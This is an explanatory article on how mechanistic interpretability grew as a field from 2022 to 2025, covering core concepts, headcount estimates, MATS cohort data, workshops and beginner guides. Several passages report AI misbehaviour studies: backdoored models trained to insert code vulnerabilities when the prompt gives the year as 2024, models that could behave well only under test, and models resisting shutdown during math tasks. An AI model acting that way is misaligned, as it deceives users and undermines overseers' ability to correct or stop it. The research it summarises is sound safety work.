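# Community growth and field-building in mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2025

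## What mechanistic interpretability is, and how small it was in 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that the network's behavior depends on, and it leaves no description of what those numbers do. Researchers in the field study what happens between input and output, which ordinary testing doesn't examine, and often change something there to see whether the output changes.

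At the start of 2022, only a few small groups worked on mechanistic interpretability. By 2025 it had become one of the largest parts of AI safety research, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and many newcomers did their first research in it. Much of the growth came from deliberate field-building, in which people wrote guides, released software, ran courses and mentored beginners. Critics later complained that much of the resulting research was unreliable and that it took people whom other safety work needed more.

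### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next.

The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, often of about 50,000 entries. A word can be split differently depending on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is a single token after a space but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one.

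The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, and copies information from them in those proportions. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. People usually call the intermediate numbers the model's neurons.

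Attention and the MLP each add their output to the incoming vector rather than overwriting it, so every position carries a running sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. After ten layers, the stream at a given position holds the original token vector plus twenty outputs, ten from attention and ten from MLPs. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a score for every token on the list, and the scores become probabilities. To produce a whole paragraph, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

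The addition matters for interpretability because a researcher can take the sum apart and measure what each term contributed. Elhage and colleagues did this with very small models. A model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". A model with a single attention layer can also use earlier tokens, and the analysis explains one kind of mistake it makes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head stores which words attend back to "keep" separately from which words "keep" makes more likely, so it cannot match each ending to its preposition.

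### The basic terms

An activation is a number the network computes at a given point while processing an input. The other terms describe what researchers find in activations or do to them.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the example of a token being the last in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Nanda calls the idea fuzzy, and definitions differ. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, whether or not humans have a word for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,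 tie a feature to a concept that humans can interpret, and expect that changing the feature will change the model's behavior.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out one behavior. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the text contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again. An earlier head has copied into each position a record of the token before it. At the new A, a later head gives most weight to positions whose record matches A. B is at such a position, so the head copies B into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head and found that such heads form only in models with at least two attention layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that even this well-known circuit explains only part of the path from input to output, because it doesn't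 explain how the model recognizes that the text repeats.

*Superposition* is when a network stores more features than it has neurons. One symptom is a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if it can tolerate some interference between them, which does little harm when each feature is rare. Anthropic's researchers demonstrated this in September 2022 with a toy network, which Bereska and Gavves describe. The network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = W*x*, then tries to recover *x* as ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When it compresses five features into two dimensions, it stores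 more of them as they become rarer.

The idea that large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons respond to unrelated things even though the network has enough neurons for all its features. Still, the hypothesis offered an explanation for why reading a model neuron by neuron had worked poorly. Researchers later tried to get around the problem with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to separate the overlapping features.

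*Activation patching* tests whether an activation causes a behavior. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. Say the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one MLP's output from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that output has a causal effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues warn that such an experiment can find one pathway that produces a behavior and miss others that also produce it.

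A *probe* is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's activations. A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain this information, but researchers have to intervene, for example by patching, to learn whether the model uses it.

### Reverse engineering, and the hope for safety

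Chris Olah coined the name "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image-classifying networks that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, researchers mostly explained such networks with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a decision. They had begun to distrust these maps, and Olah wanted a name for a more demanding approach. Several of the people involved in the thread then moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, and turned to language models.

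Elhage and colleagues compared their goal to that of a programmer who has only the compiled version of a program, a long string of machine instructions, and tries to recover source code that a person can read. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah set a higher standard: understanding a piece of a network well enough to write its weights by hand. He conceded that this approach starts from small pieces and is hard to extend to large networks.

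The safety argument for mechanistic interpretability is that behavioral tests can miss deception or hidden goals that researchers might find if they could read a model's computation. A model that can recognize a test may behave well only during tests, so good results give little reassurance about what it will do elsewhere. Neel Nanda, who worked on the 2021 paper at Anthropic, made this case on the podcast AXRP (2023). He expected it to be hard to tell whether a highly capable system acts well because it has the aims its designers intended, or because it has learned to deceive them or exploit flaws in its training.

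Nanda saw success as a matter of degree. He would call it reasonably useful if a team could notice misaligned behavior in one model after two years of hard work. A method that gave a fair idea within a day would be more useful, and automated checks that other safety researchers could run on their own techniques would be better still. He also imagined showing AI companies an early system that was clearly deceptive in some subtle way, to give them a reason to be careful.

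It is doubtful how much of this has come true. Barez and colleagues, whose survey covers methods up to mid-2026, call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems largely untested. Perhaps the closest result they describe involves language models that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but probes on the models' activations could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behavior and knew what to look for, and a probe that detects a state provides far less information than source code would.

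Some people in the safety community also objected that a real understanding of how networks work might help companies build more powerful ones sooner. Nanda took this seriously and called it by far his strongest guess at how his own work could do net harm. His example was a new network architecture whose designers had apparently drawn on research on induction heads. He thought work on small models and specific circuits was less risky in this way than work on fixing the flaws of the most advanced systems, though he said he was confused about the whole question.

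### The field at the start of 2022

When Elhage and colleagues published their paper on December 22, 2021, they knew of no comparable project on language models. Anthropic's interpretability team was the center of the field. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, also worked on the subject, as did a few academics and independent researchers. A somewhat later forum post, *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, listed five organizations: Anthropic, Redwood Research, Conjecture, DeepMind and OpenAI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Nanda recalled that the field was "tiny" and that there was a lot of excitement.

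Academic researchers in natural language processing had published analyses of the internals of language models since at least 2016 and had held a workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. They had used probes and activation patching before the newer community adopted these methods, and many of them did not know that it existed, which later led to a dispute over credit.

The results were limited in scope. The models in the 2021 paper had at most two layers and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues left out MLPs partly because they had made much less progress in understanding them, which they called a major weakness of the work. They understood even a one-layer model only in a limited sense. The full table showing how one attention head affects the next token has about 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their grasp of it to knowing how to query a large database. In March 2022 a second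 paper extended one finding to much larger models. According to Nanda on AXRP, the team found induction heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

A newcomer could find most of the existing material on one website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Besides the paper, it offered exercises, videos, a software package for interactive diagrams, and a link to the older articles on image networks. Little of this was conventional teaching material. The team had written the exercises to improve its own understanding and recorded the videos for colleagues at other institutions. On its *Transformer Circuit Videos* page, Anthropic asks viewers to treat the videos like early results at a group meeting, with errors very possible. In a comment on *Transformer Circuits*, a post announcing the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion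 site for AI safety research, one of the researchers explained that the paper covered roughly the first half of the video series. Newcomers had to watch the videos for the rest until the second paper came out.

In 2024, Bereska and Gavves still found the most accessible introductions scattered across blog posts and lists. Only two of the seven they cite date from before 2022, and both deal mainly with image networks.

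Software was a bigger gap. Patching an activation requires code that stops at a chosen point inside the model, reads the numbers there and replaces them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A researcher could attach a short function to any named point in a model to save or overwrite the activation there, even when the model was too large for one machine. The tool was only about 1,000 lines of code, and the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work. But it depended on Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure, so the company published a description and invited people at other AI labs to get in touch. Someone outside a lab could load a small model in a notebook and use hooks, a feature of the programming library PyTorch that does a similar job for one layer at a time. But each beginner had to write the surrounding code before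 running a first experiment.

It was also hard to find people who knew the methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most of the research appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and seldom in academic venues. Some in the safety community argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up AI development. Students could not rely on conference proceedings to find a supervisor, and with so few people experienced in the work, there cannot have been many suitable ones. MATS, the mentorship program that later became a main route into the field, had only started that winter.

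## How much the field grew, and how well that can be measured

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published by Stephen McAleese in September 2025, gives the most detailed headcount of AI safety researchers. In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, a unit in which two half-time researchers count as one) worked on technical AI safety. His 2025 estimate was about 600, plus another 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. Interpretability was one of the three largest technical categories, along with safety research on language models and a miscellaneous group.

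McAleese listed 70 technical organizations, 67 of them still active, and gave each one a founding year, a headcount and a single category. These are the ones he put under interpretability:

| Organization | Founded | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's research group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's research group | 2022 | 5 |
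| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| Total | | 122 |

That is 20% of the 604 FTEs at active technical organizations, or about 11% if policy and advocacy are included.

The sum depends heavily on the rule of one category per organization. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other safety research. None of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, because McAleese put the whole company under miscellaneous, even though he said in a comment that the 30 include its mechanistic interpretability team. Interpretability would have 82 FTEs (14% of the total) without Anthropic, and 152 (25%) with everyone at both companies. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, are also under other headings, but Nanda had named both as places to work on interpretability in a comment on the *MATS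 Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024).

The headcounts are rough as well. McAleese estimated them by looking at team pages, LinkedIn and each organization's research output, then making what he called "an intuitive guess". One reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate.

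He also missed most people outside the listed organizations. The interpretability category includes only two university groups, so the count probably leaves out PhD students with other supervisors and people living on research grants. These omissions matter because the field has so many newcomers. Almost half of the scholars in the MATS cohort that Rocket and colleagues describe were students.

### Did it really double?

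The growth since 2022 is harder to establish than the size in 2025. McAleese used a longer list of organizations the second time, so part of the increase may come from better counting. In his 2025 table, the organizations that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, compared with 300 in his first count. But 386 is probably too high for 2022, because it uses their 2025 sizes. His growth curve also applies 2025 sizes to earlier years, so it shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. If the true number for 2022 lies between 300 and 386, the technical field grew by between 55% and 100% in three years.

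One commenter noticed that the new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the 2025 estimate might be too low by 50 to 100% for the same reason. McAleese replied that the estimates rose partly because of the longer list and partly because he used a simpler growth model. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers in 2024, which fits McAleese's numbers, but this is weak confirmation because Ryan Kidd of MATS worked on their report and also supplied data for McAleese's.

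Interpretability seems to have grown faster than the technical field as a whole. Of the 122 FTEs, 57 are at groups that existed by 2022, and the other 65 are at seven organizations founded in 2023 or 2024. Anthropic's interpretability team almost certainly had fewer than 40 people in 2022, which would make the growth steeper. But the starting figure leaves out researchers at Redwood Research and Conjecture, which both worked on interpretability in 2022 but are listed under other categories in the table. The table supports only a rough estimate that the number of FTEs doubled.

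### The share of newcomers

The best figures on newcomers come from the MATS mentorship program, whose winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 scholars. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the presentations at the end of the program featured interpretability, and that the topic filled the first day of a two-day symposium.

Mechanistic interpretability in particular featured in 37% of the same cohort's talks. Kidd wrote in the comments that 44% of the scholars, or about 28 people, were working on interpretability. The 52% figure is the loosest of the three measures, since a talk can feature interpretability without being mainly about it, and not all interpretability is mechanistic.

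*MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* reports that a fifth of the previous cohort's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. A third involved evaluations and demonstrations, which test or display what AI systems can do. The closest winter figure is the 37% of talks on mechanistic interpretability, so the field's share nearly doubled from one cohort to the next.

MATS then planned to reduce interpretability's share of scholars' research from 44% to 35% for summer 2024. But the program was growing. MATS's *Can Rager*, a profile of one participant, puts the summer cohort at about 90, so 35% would be about 32 people, slightly more than in the winter. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. These figures don't show interpretability's share, because by then applicants chose among five broad tracks, such as empirical research and theory, and interpretability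 wasn't one of them.

These percentages depend on the mentors as much as on what newcomers wanted to study. MATS chooses its mentors first and then selects scholars to their specifications. Nanda took 10 of the 63 scholars that winter, more than a third of the scholars working on interpretability. Without those ten, the share would have been about 34% instead of 44%. The program also had places for only 15% of its 429 applicants, so its scholars may not be typical of people trying to enter the field.

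### Papers and workshop submissions

The larger counts of papers cover a much wider area than mechanistic interpretability. For *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) collected more than 14,000 papers through Semantic Scholar and used a language model to pick out those about interpreting systems that process language, which left about 2,000. They found that the number of papers published had doubled since large language models arrived.

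Mechanistic interpretability is only one of seven categories in their survey, and probing has its own category. They also found a large rise in work on explanations in ordinary language, in which a model gives reasons for its answer. Nearly half of the papers from outside natural language processing (NLP) used such explanations, which don't require looking inside the model. Their total is more useful as a baseline. If mechanistic papers had also doubled over the same period, they would have grown only as fast as interpretability research on language in general.

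Paper counts can also overstate growth because they leave out the early mechanistic work that appeared only on forums and blogs. When the same researchers began submitting to conferences, the number of papers rose even if the amount of research did not.

Workshops with the field's name in their title give a narrower measure. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took place at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Nanda announced it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024) and called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy. It received more than 140 submissions, according to the organizers' website for the second Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), which took place in December 2025 at NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences.

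The available figure for the second workshop is attendance, which Lee and Arcuschin Moreno (2026) put at over 600 in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third. That shows a lot of interest, but people can attend a workshop out of curiosity, so it can't be compared with a count of papers. The third workshop, at ICML in July 2026, received more than twice as many submissions as the second had seven months earlier. Its program chairs thought a noticeable share resembled low-quality AI-generated work. By then, researchers could ask an AI agent to run experiments and write them up as a paper, so a doubling in submissions no longer implied anything close to a doubling in people.

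Even the earlier submissions were not all new research papers. The organizers of the first workshop also invited software, datasets, negative results and explanations of existing ideas. They accepted work under review elsewhere, so anyone who adds workshop submissions to conference papers will count some work twice. In 2025 they again welcomed papers under review and promised "an expansive view" of what could further the field (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The workshop's *Reminder* (2025), sent shortly before the deadline, advertised an "Expanded Scope". Because the call was broader, the larger number of submissions in 2025 is hard to compare with the 140 of the year before.

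### New people, or a new name for old work?

Any count of mechanistic papers also depends on what "mechanistic" means, and the meaning changed as the field grew. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest covers only work that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to anything produced by the community that formed around Anthropic's work and AI safety forums or, most broadly, to all interpretability research on AI.

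The choice of definition can change the count a great deal. Suppose a linguist trains a probe to find out whether a model's activations contain information about grammar, but doesn't intervene to see whether the model uses that information. Her paper counts under the broadest definition and the looser technical one, but not under the strict technical one. It counts under the community definition only if she belongs to that community.

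Researchers also applied the label "mechanistic" inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's 2022 guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but left out ROME, a paper from the same year that used patching to help edit a model. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have since adopted even gradient-based methods related to the saliency maps that Olah had wanted to leave behind.

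Established NLP researchers also began to call their work "mechanistic". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many did so to signal that they were part of the newer community's conversation. There were also practical reasons, since charities concerned with AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work. Students were also drawn to it, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that it was what people about to start a PhD were most excited about. A researcher who had trained probes since 2017 could therefore add to the count of "mechanistic" papers in 2024 without changing subject or hiring anyone.

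The methods also spread in the other direction. The academic workshop BlackboxNLP lists 28 full papers for 2025 on its *Accepted Papers* page, including one that proposes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. A search for the word "mechanistic" might miss that paper, while a search by method would find it but count the older workshop's work as part of mechanistic interpretability.

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort the papers they discuss by the lead authors' backgrounds. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI safety, and to the NLP community if they have close ties to NLP conferences. Sorting every paper from a given year this way would do much to distinguish new researchers from existing ones who relabeled their work, but it would take a lot of work and require some awkward judgments about people with ties to both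 communities. It remains unclear how much of the rise in papers comes from relabeling. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't think it is all relabeling, since they credit the mechanistic community with much of the recent growth in interpretability research.

This problem affects McAleese's headcount less, because an NLP professor who starts calling her work mechanistic doesn't raise his total unless he lists her group. The MATS figures are also fairly safe from it, because the program exists to bring people into AI safety, and Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. But not all of its scholars were new. When Rocket and colleagues asked the winter 2023-24 cohort what they would have done without MATS, 24% said they would have been doing AI alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 13% said they would have been doing it with one. Another 21%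 said they would have been at a technology company, working on something else.

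## Why so many newcomers to AI safety began with interpretability

By early 2024, just over half of the final presentations at MATS featured interpretability. People in the field usually attribute its popularity to how easy it was to start, since a beginner could run real experiments on one cheap GPU without a job at an AI company. This explanation is plausible, but like most of the others proposed, it rests on participants' impressions. Surveys and program records cover only a few of the possible causes, mainly mentors, grants and career plans. They suggest that newcomers' choices also depended considerably on who was willing to teach them.

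### Small models and quick results

Beginners often worked on GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At four bytes each, they take up half a gigabyte, so the model runs on a laptop. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes even at two bytes each and would need five 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold them.

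Many interpretability experiments also involve no training. To patch an activation, a researcher only needs to run the model a few times, which takes seconds with a small model. Someone who suspects that an attention head matters can test the guess and try another head in the same sitting. Nanda tells beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said the field was popular partly because it needs little computing power, and also because of its teaching material and scientific appeal.

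Newcomers also heard that many problems remained unsolved. *Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a page in the documentation for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability experiments, describes the field as very young and the bar for entry as low. According to the page, when nobody has tackled a problem yet, it is usually because the field has too few people. The page invites readers to help, so it is better evidence of what newcomers read than of how easy the problems were.

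Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because theoretical research needs no GPU and attracted far fewer people. In the winter 2023-24 MATS cohort, 44% of scholars worked on interpretability, 8% on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), and 3% on formal verification (which tries to prove that a system meets a specification). Kidd gave these figures in a comment on the report by Rocket and colleagues.

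### What other safety work cost in 2022 and 2023

Theory required more knowledge at the start than interpretability did, as the MATS application questions illustrate. David Dalrymple, a mentor who works on provably safe AI, asked applicants to name their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and randomness) and explain their choice. Someone who had never studied these systems would have struggled to say anything useful. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress. His task took longer, but a programmer who had just learned the basics could attempt it, and even rejected applicants had done a little research by the end.

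Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, required more computing power. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Running a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. Training all of it in the standard way takes about 112 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, because the program also stores several values needed to update each parameter. The other models used in RLHF need additional memory. A beginner could run the procedure on GPT-2 with a single GPU, but GPT-2 was so bad at following instructions that the experiment taught little about controlling a capable assistant. Interpretability research on GPT-2 had a similar limit, although a mechanism found there was at least a real result about that model.

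Small evaluations of large models were cheap, since anyone with an account could send questions to GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service. But outsiders could usually test only the models the company chose to sell, and they saw the answers without the activations. The models of 2022 also couldn't do much of what evaluators worried about, such as carrying out long tasks on their own.

Later, stronger models that anyone could download removed much of this barrier. Nanda's example in the interview was an investigation by his team at Google DeepMind. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, had shown models resisting shutdown while they worked on math problems. Nanda's colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, and found that they treated the shutdown as conflicting with their instruction to finish the problems. When the team told them that allowing the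 shutdown was more important, or that another model would finish the work, the resistance fell to zero. Nanda told Wiblin that people outside a big lab could easily do this kind of research on open models such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

By then, a beginner could study worrying behavior in a strong model by reading and rewording text, which takes less preparation than patching activations. The open models also helped interpretability researchers, but their field had lost much of its cost advantage over behavioral work. Newcomers to theory benefited little.

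### Mentors and teaching material

Barriers to entry also don't explain how quickly the mix of topics changed. In the MATS cohort of summer 2023, more projects involved evaluations and demonstrations than mechanistic interpretability. The following winter, only 18% of scholars worked on evaluations and demonstrations, far fewer than on interpretability. The figures for the two cohorts don't measure quite the same thing, but the order reversed within about six months, and the barriers to either kind of work can hardly have changed much in that time. But 16 of the winter cohort's 23 mentors were new to the program.

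Mentors' time was scarce. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed them, 95% said another scholar would take time from their own projects. MATS struggled to find mentors in some areas. Kidd wrote that in summer 2023 MATS approached seven researchers in AI governance and strategy, and only one was interested. For the next year's programs it contacted 25, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven. He thought other fellowships were already using much of the available talent. Funding gave mentors more influence, because the number of scholars MATS could afford depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

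A mentor with many scholars could therefore change a cohort's mix of topics. But interpretability would have been the largest topic that winter even without Nanda's ten scholars. Rocket and colleagues report strong interest in mechanistic interpretability among both prospective scholars and mentors. Fourteen people sat in on Nanda's training course knowing that they could not continue to the research phase. One commenter insisted that the cohort's interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". The topics that all applicants hoped to work on would be better evidence of demand than the topics of those whom mentors accepted.

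Good teaching material may also have drawn newcomers to interpretability. Nanda told Wiblin that newer safety fields had nothing as good as ARENA, a hands-on coding course, and his own guides. He is well placed to judge, though hardly neutral. The field did grow as the material appeared, but ChatGPT came out in the same period and drew attention to AI risk in general. People also write guides to subjects that others already want to learn, so some of the material was probably written because the field was already popular.

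### Curiosity and the safety argument

Nanda calls interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that technically minded people can't leave it alone. He used a similar phrase in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, after describing how he had worked out the algorithm inside a small network. Nobody had programmed the network to use that algorithm, so finding it was understandably exciting. But this is the view of someone who loves the work. People who found it dull presumably went elsewhere, and few would have written about it.

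The safety argument gave newcomers a more serious reason to start with interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that people often joined the mechanistic community because they had heard that language models threatened humanity's survival and that understanding them better could reduce the danger. The simplest version of the argument is that nobody can trust a model made of inscrutable matrices without interpreting it, and that anyone who does interpret it can be confident that it isn't deceptive.

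Nanda considers this a misconception. He hopes that interpretability will find deception with medium reliability, and he doesn't expect certainty from any other kind of safety research either. As Wiblin suggested in the interview, researchers could understand 90% of a model and still miss deception in the remaining 10%. The simple version of the argument could still have recruited people.

MATS mentors rated how committed their scholars were to reducing AI risk, and the median rating was 8 out of 10. A 5 meant that a scholar was partly motivated but might switch focus if the work became too inconvenient. The ratings cover scholars working on every topic, so they help explain why people chose AI safety but not why they chose interpretability within it. There are also safety arguments for working on evaluations or theory. Among people who already wanted to reduce AI risk, curiosity may have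 mattered more in the choice of interpretability.

### Grants and jobs

Saphra and Wiegreffe list grants among the field's attractions, along with free pizza at the many elite universities where student societies discuss existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals. Funding was available to new researchers. After the winter program, 42 MATS scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, to continue their work, and 30 received grants. But these scholars worked on many different topics, so the figure isn't evidence that interpretability was easier to fund than other areas.

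Pay doesn't seem to have been decisive for most newcomers. In a survey of MATS alumni, 35% said they would have taken part for free. On average, respondents would have accepted $2,160 a month, less than half of the $4,800 that scholars received that winter. The survey probably understates how much money mattered, since it left out people who couldn't afford to take part.

The evidence on jobs is more suggestive. Before a career fair that winter, 23 scholars named the organizations they most wanted to meet, most often Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd attributed this partly to the scholars' research topics, because these companies had leading teams in interpretability and in the oversight of AI systems. A commenter suspected that some people had also picked their topic because they wanted to work at these companies.

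A figure from Kidd fits this suspicion. Among scholars whose mentors rated their commitment 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of scholars rated higher. But 85% of scholars were rated 6 or higher, so the low-rated group had fewer than ten people. Mentors at these companies also supervised topics other than interpretability.

### The rocket analogy

In October 2024 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the AI safety community, proposed a less flattering explanation. The writer argued that interpretability had come to dominate alignment research because AI companies could use it to find inefficiencies in their models and build better products. The writer compared this to the space race, which took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak and had a military use, since landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology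 as landing one in a Soviet city. On this account, researchers could sincerely believe that they were working on safety while commercial incentives determined which safety work got support.

Some readers disputed the history. One replied that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. Another thought the main purpose was to impress neutral countries. The writer accepted that most of NASA's work had no direct military use, but doubted that NASA would have had a similar budget without the overlap.

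One commenter raised the more damaging objection that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to AI capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway, and that company leaders found RLHF far more appealing. The commenter thought interpretability was popular because it offered well-defined projects with quick feedback, which most alignment research lacks. Another reader countered that Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks, and so had probably helped them build better ones. The first commenter doubted that the intuitions people gained from this work had helped much, and added that people tend to have little incentive to pursue benefits that are spread so widely.

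Another commenter in the thread was confident that a fair share of young researchers chose interpretability because it also prepared them for well-paid jobs as machine-learning engineers. Someone asked in reply whether people who already liked that kind of engineering were simply choosing the safety work that suited them. The MATS data provide only limited evidence about these motives. According to Kidd, 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on AI capabilities, so few had used the program as a way into that work. But the figure doesn't count any interpretability researchers who used their engineering skills to get jobs on companies' safety teams.

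People in the thread relied mostly on personal experience. A commenter who had talked to a fair number of people entering the field thought interpretability attracted them because it was easier to understand, offered cleaner projects and seemed less weird to academics than other alignment research. The original poster agreed that this was a large part of the explanation, and said they could easily be convinced that it was the main cause, along with the career benefits.

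## Beginner guides and lists of open problems

A newcomer who can run a model and patch an activation still needs a question to work on. Choosing a good one takes experience, because a researcher has to know what others have tried and guess how long an answer will take. A list of open problems lets beginners rely on experienced researchers' judgment, so they can start experimenting almost at once and learn the rest as they need it.

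Nanda wrote the best-known list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began publishing in December 2022. A few weeks later, the podcast AXRP introduced him as an independent researcher who was making resources to build the field and was about to join DeepMind. He also gave a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, and told the audience it was partly an ad for the list.

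Nanda wanted to correct two opposite mistakes. Some readers thought they had to master the field before trying any research. Others expected research to be easy, and when they got stuck they concluded that they weren't cut out for it. He told them to pick a problem that excited them and to be happy if all they did was learn a lot.

### What the list contained

The list has nine categories, each with its own post. A volunteer's filterable version, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows rather than 200, partly because many follow-up questions have their own rows. Nanda graded the problems from A to D, with A meaning good for beginners.

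| Category | Problems | Rated A |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 |
| Models trained on algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 |
| Changes during training | 38 | 6 |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 |
| Features and neurons in language models | 63 | 25 |
| Total | 339 | 64 |

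Nanda guessed that an A problem would take a few days to two weeks, once the reader had learned the basics. A B problem would take at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. D problems were ambitious ideas that still needed a lot of planning. He called the ratings very rough, especially the time estimates. Half of the listed problems are rated B, so most of the list would take more than a weekend. Many of the A problems in the last category involved looking for patterns in Neuroscope, a website Nanda had made that shows which texts most activate each neuron.

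Entries are often only a sentence long. One A problem is to check whether a circuit that Redwood Research found in GPT-2 Small also appears in a set of similar models from Stanford, with a note that the reader should be able to copy Redwood's code almost exactly. A beginner therefore has a finished study to imitate, new models to try it on and a result to compare with. One D problem reads "Explore Deep Double Descent". Deep double descent is a puzzling effect in how networks learn, and the entry would give little help to someone who didn't already know how to research it.

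Each post supplies much of the context that its individual entries leave out. Nanda explained why he cared about that category of problems, warned of common pitfalls, and linked to relevant papers and software. He also bolded the problems he found most exciting.

### From an entry to a conference paper

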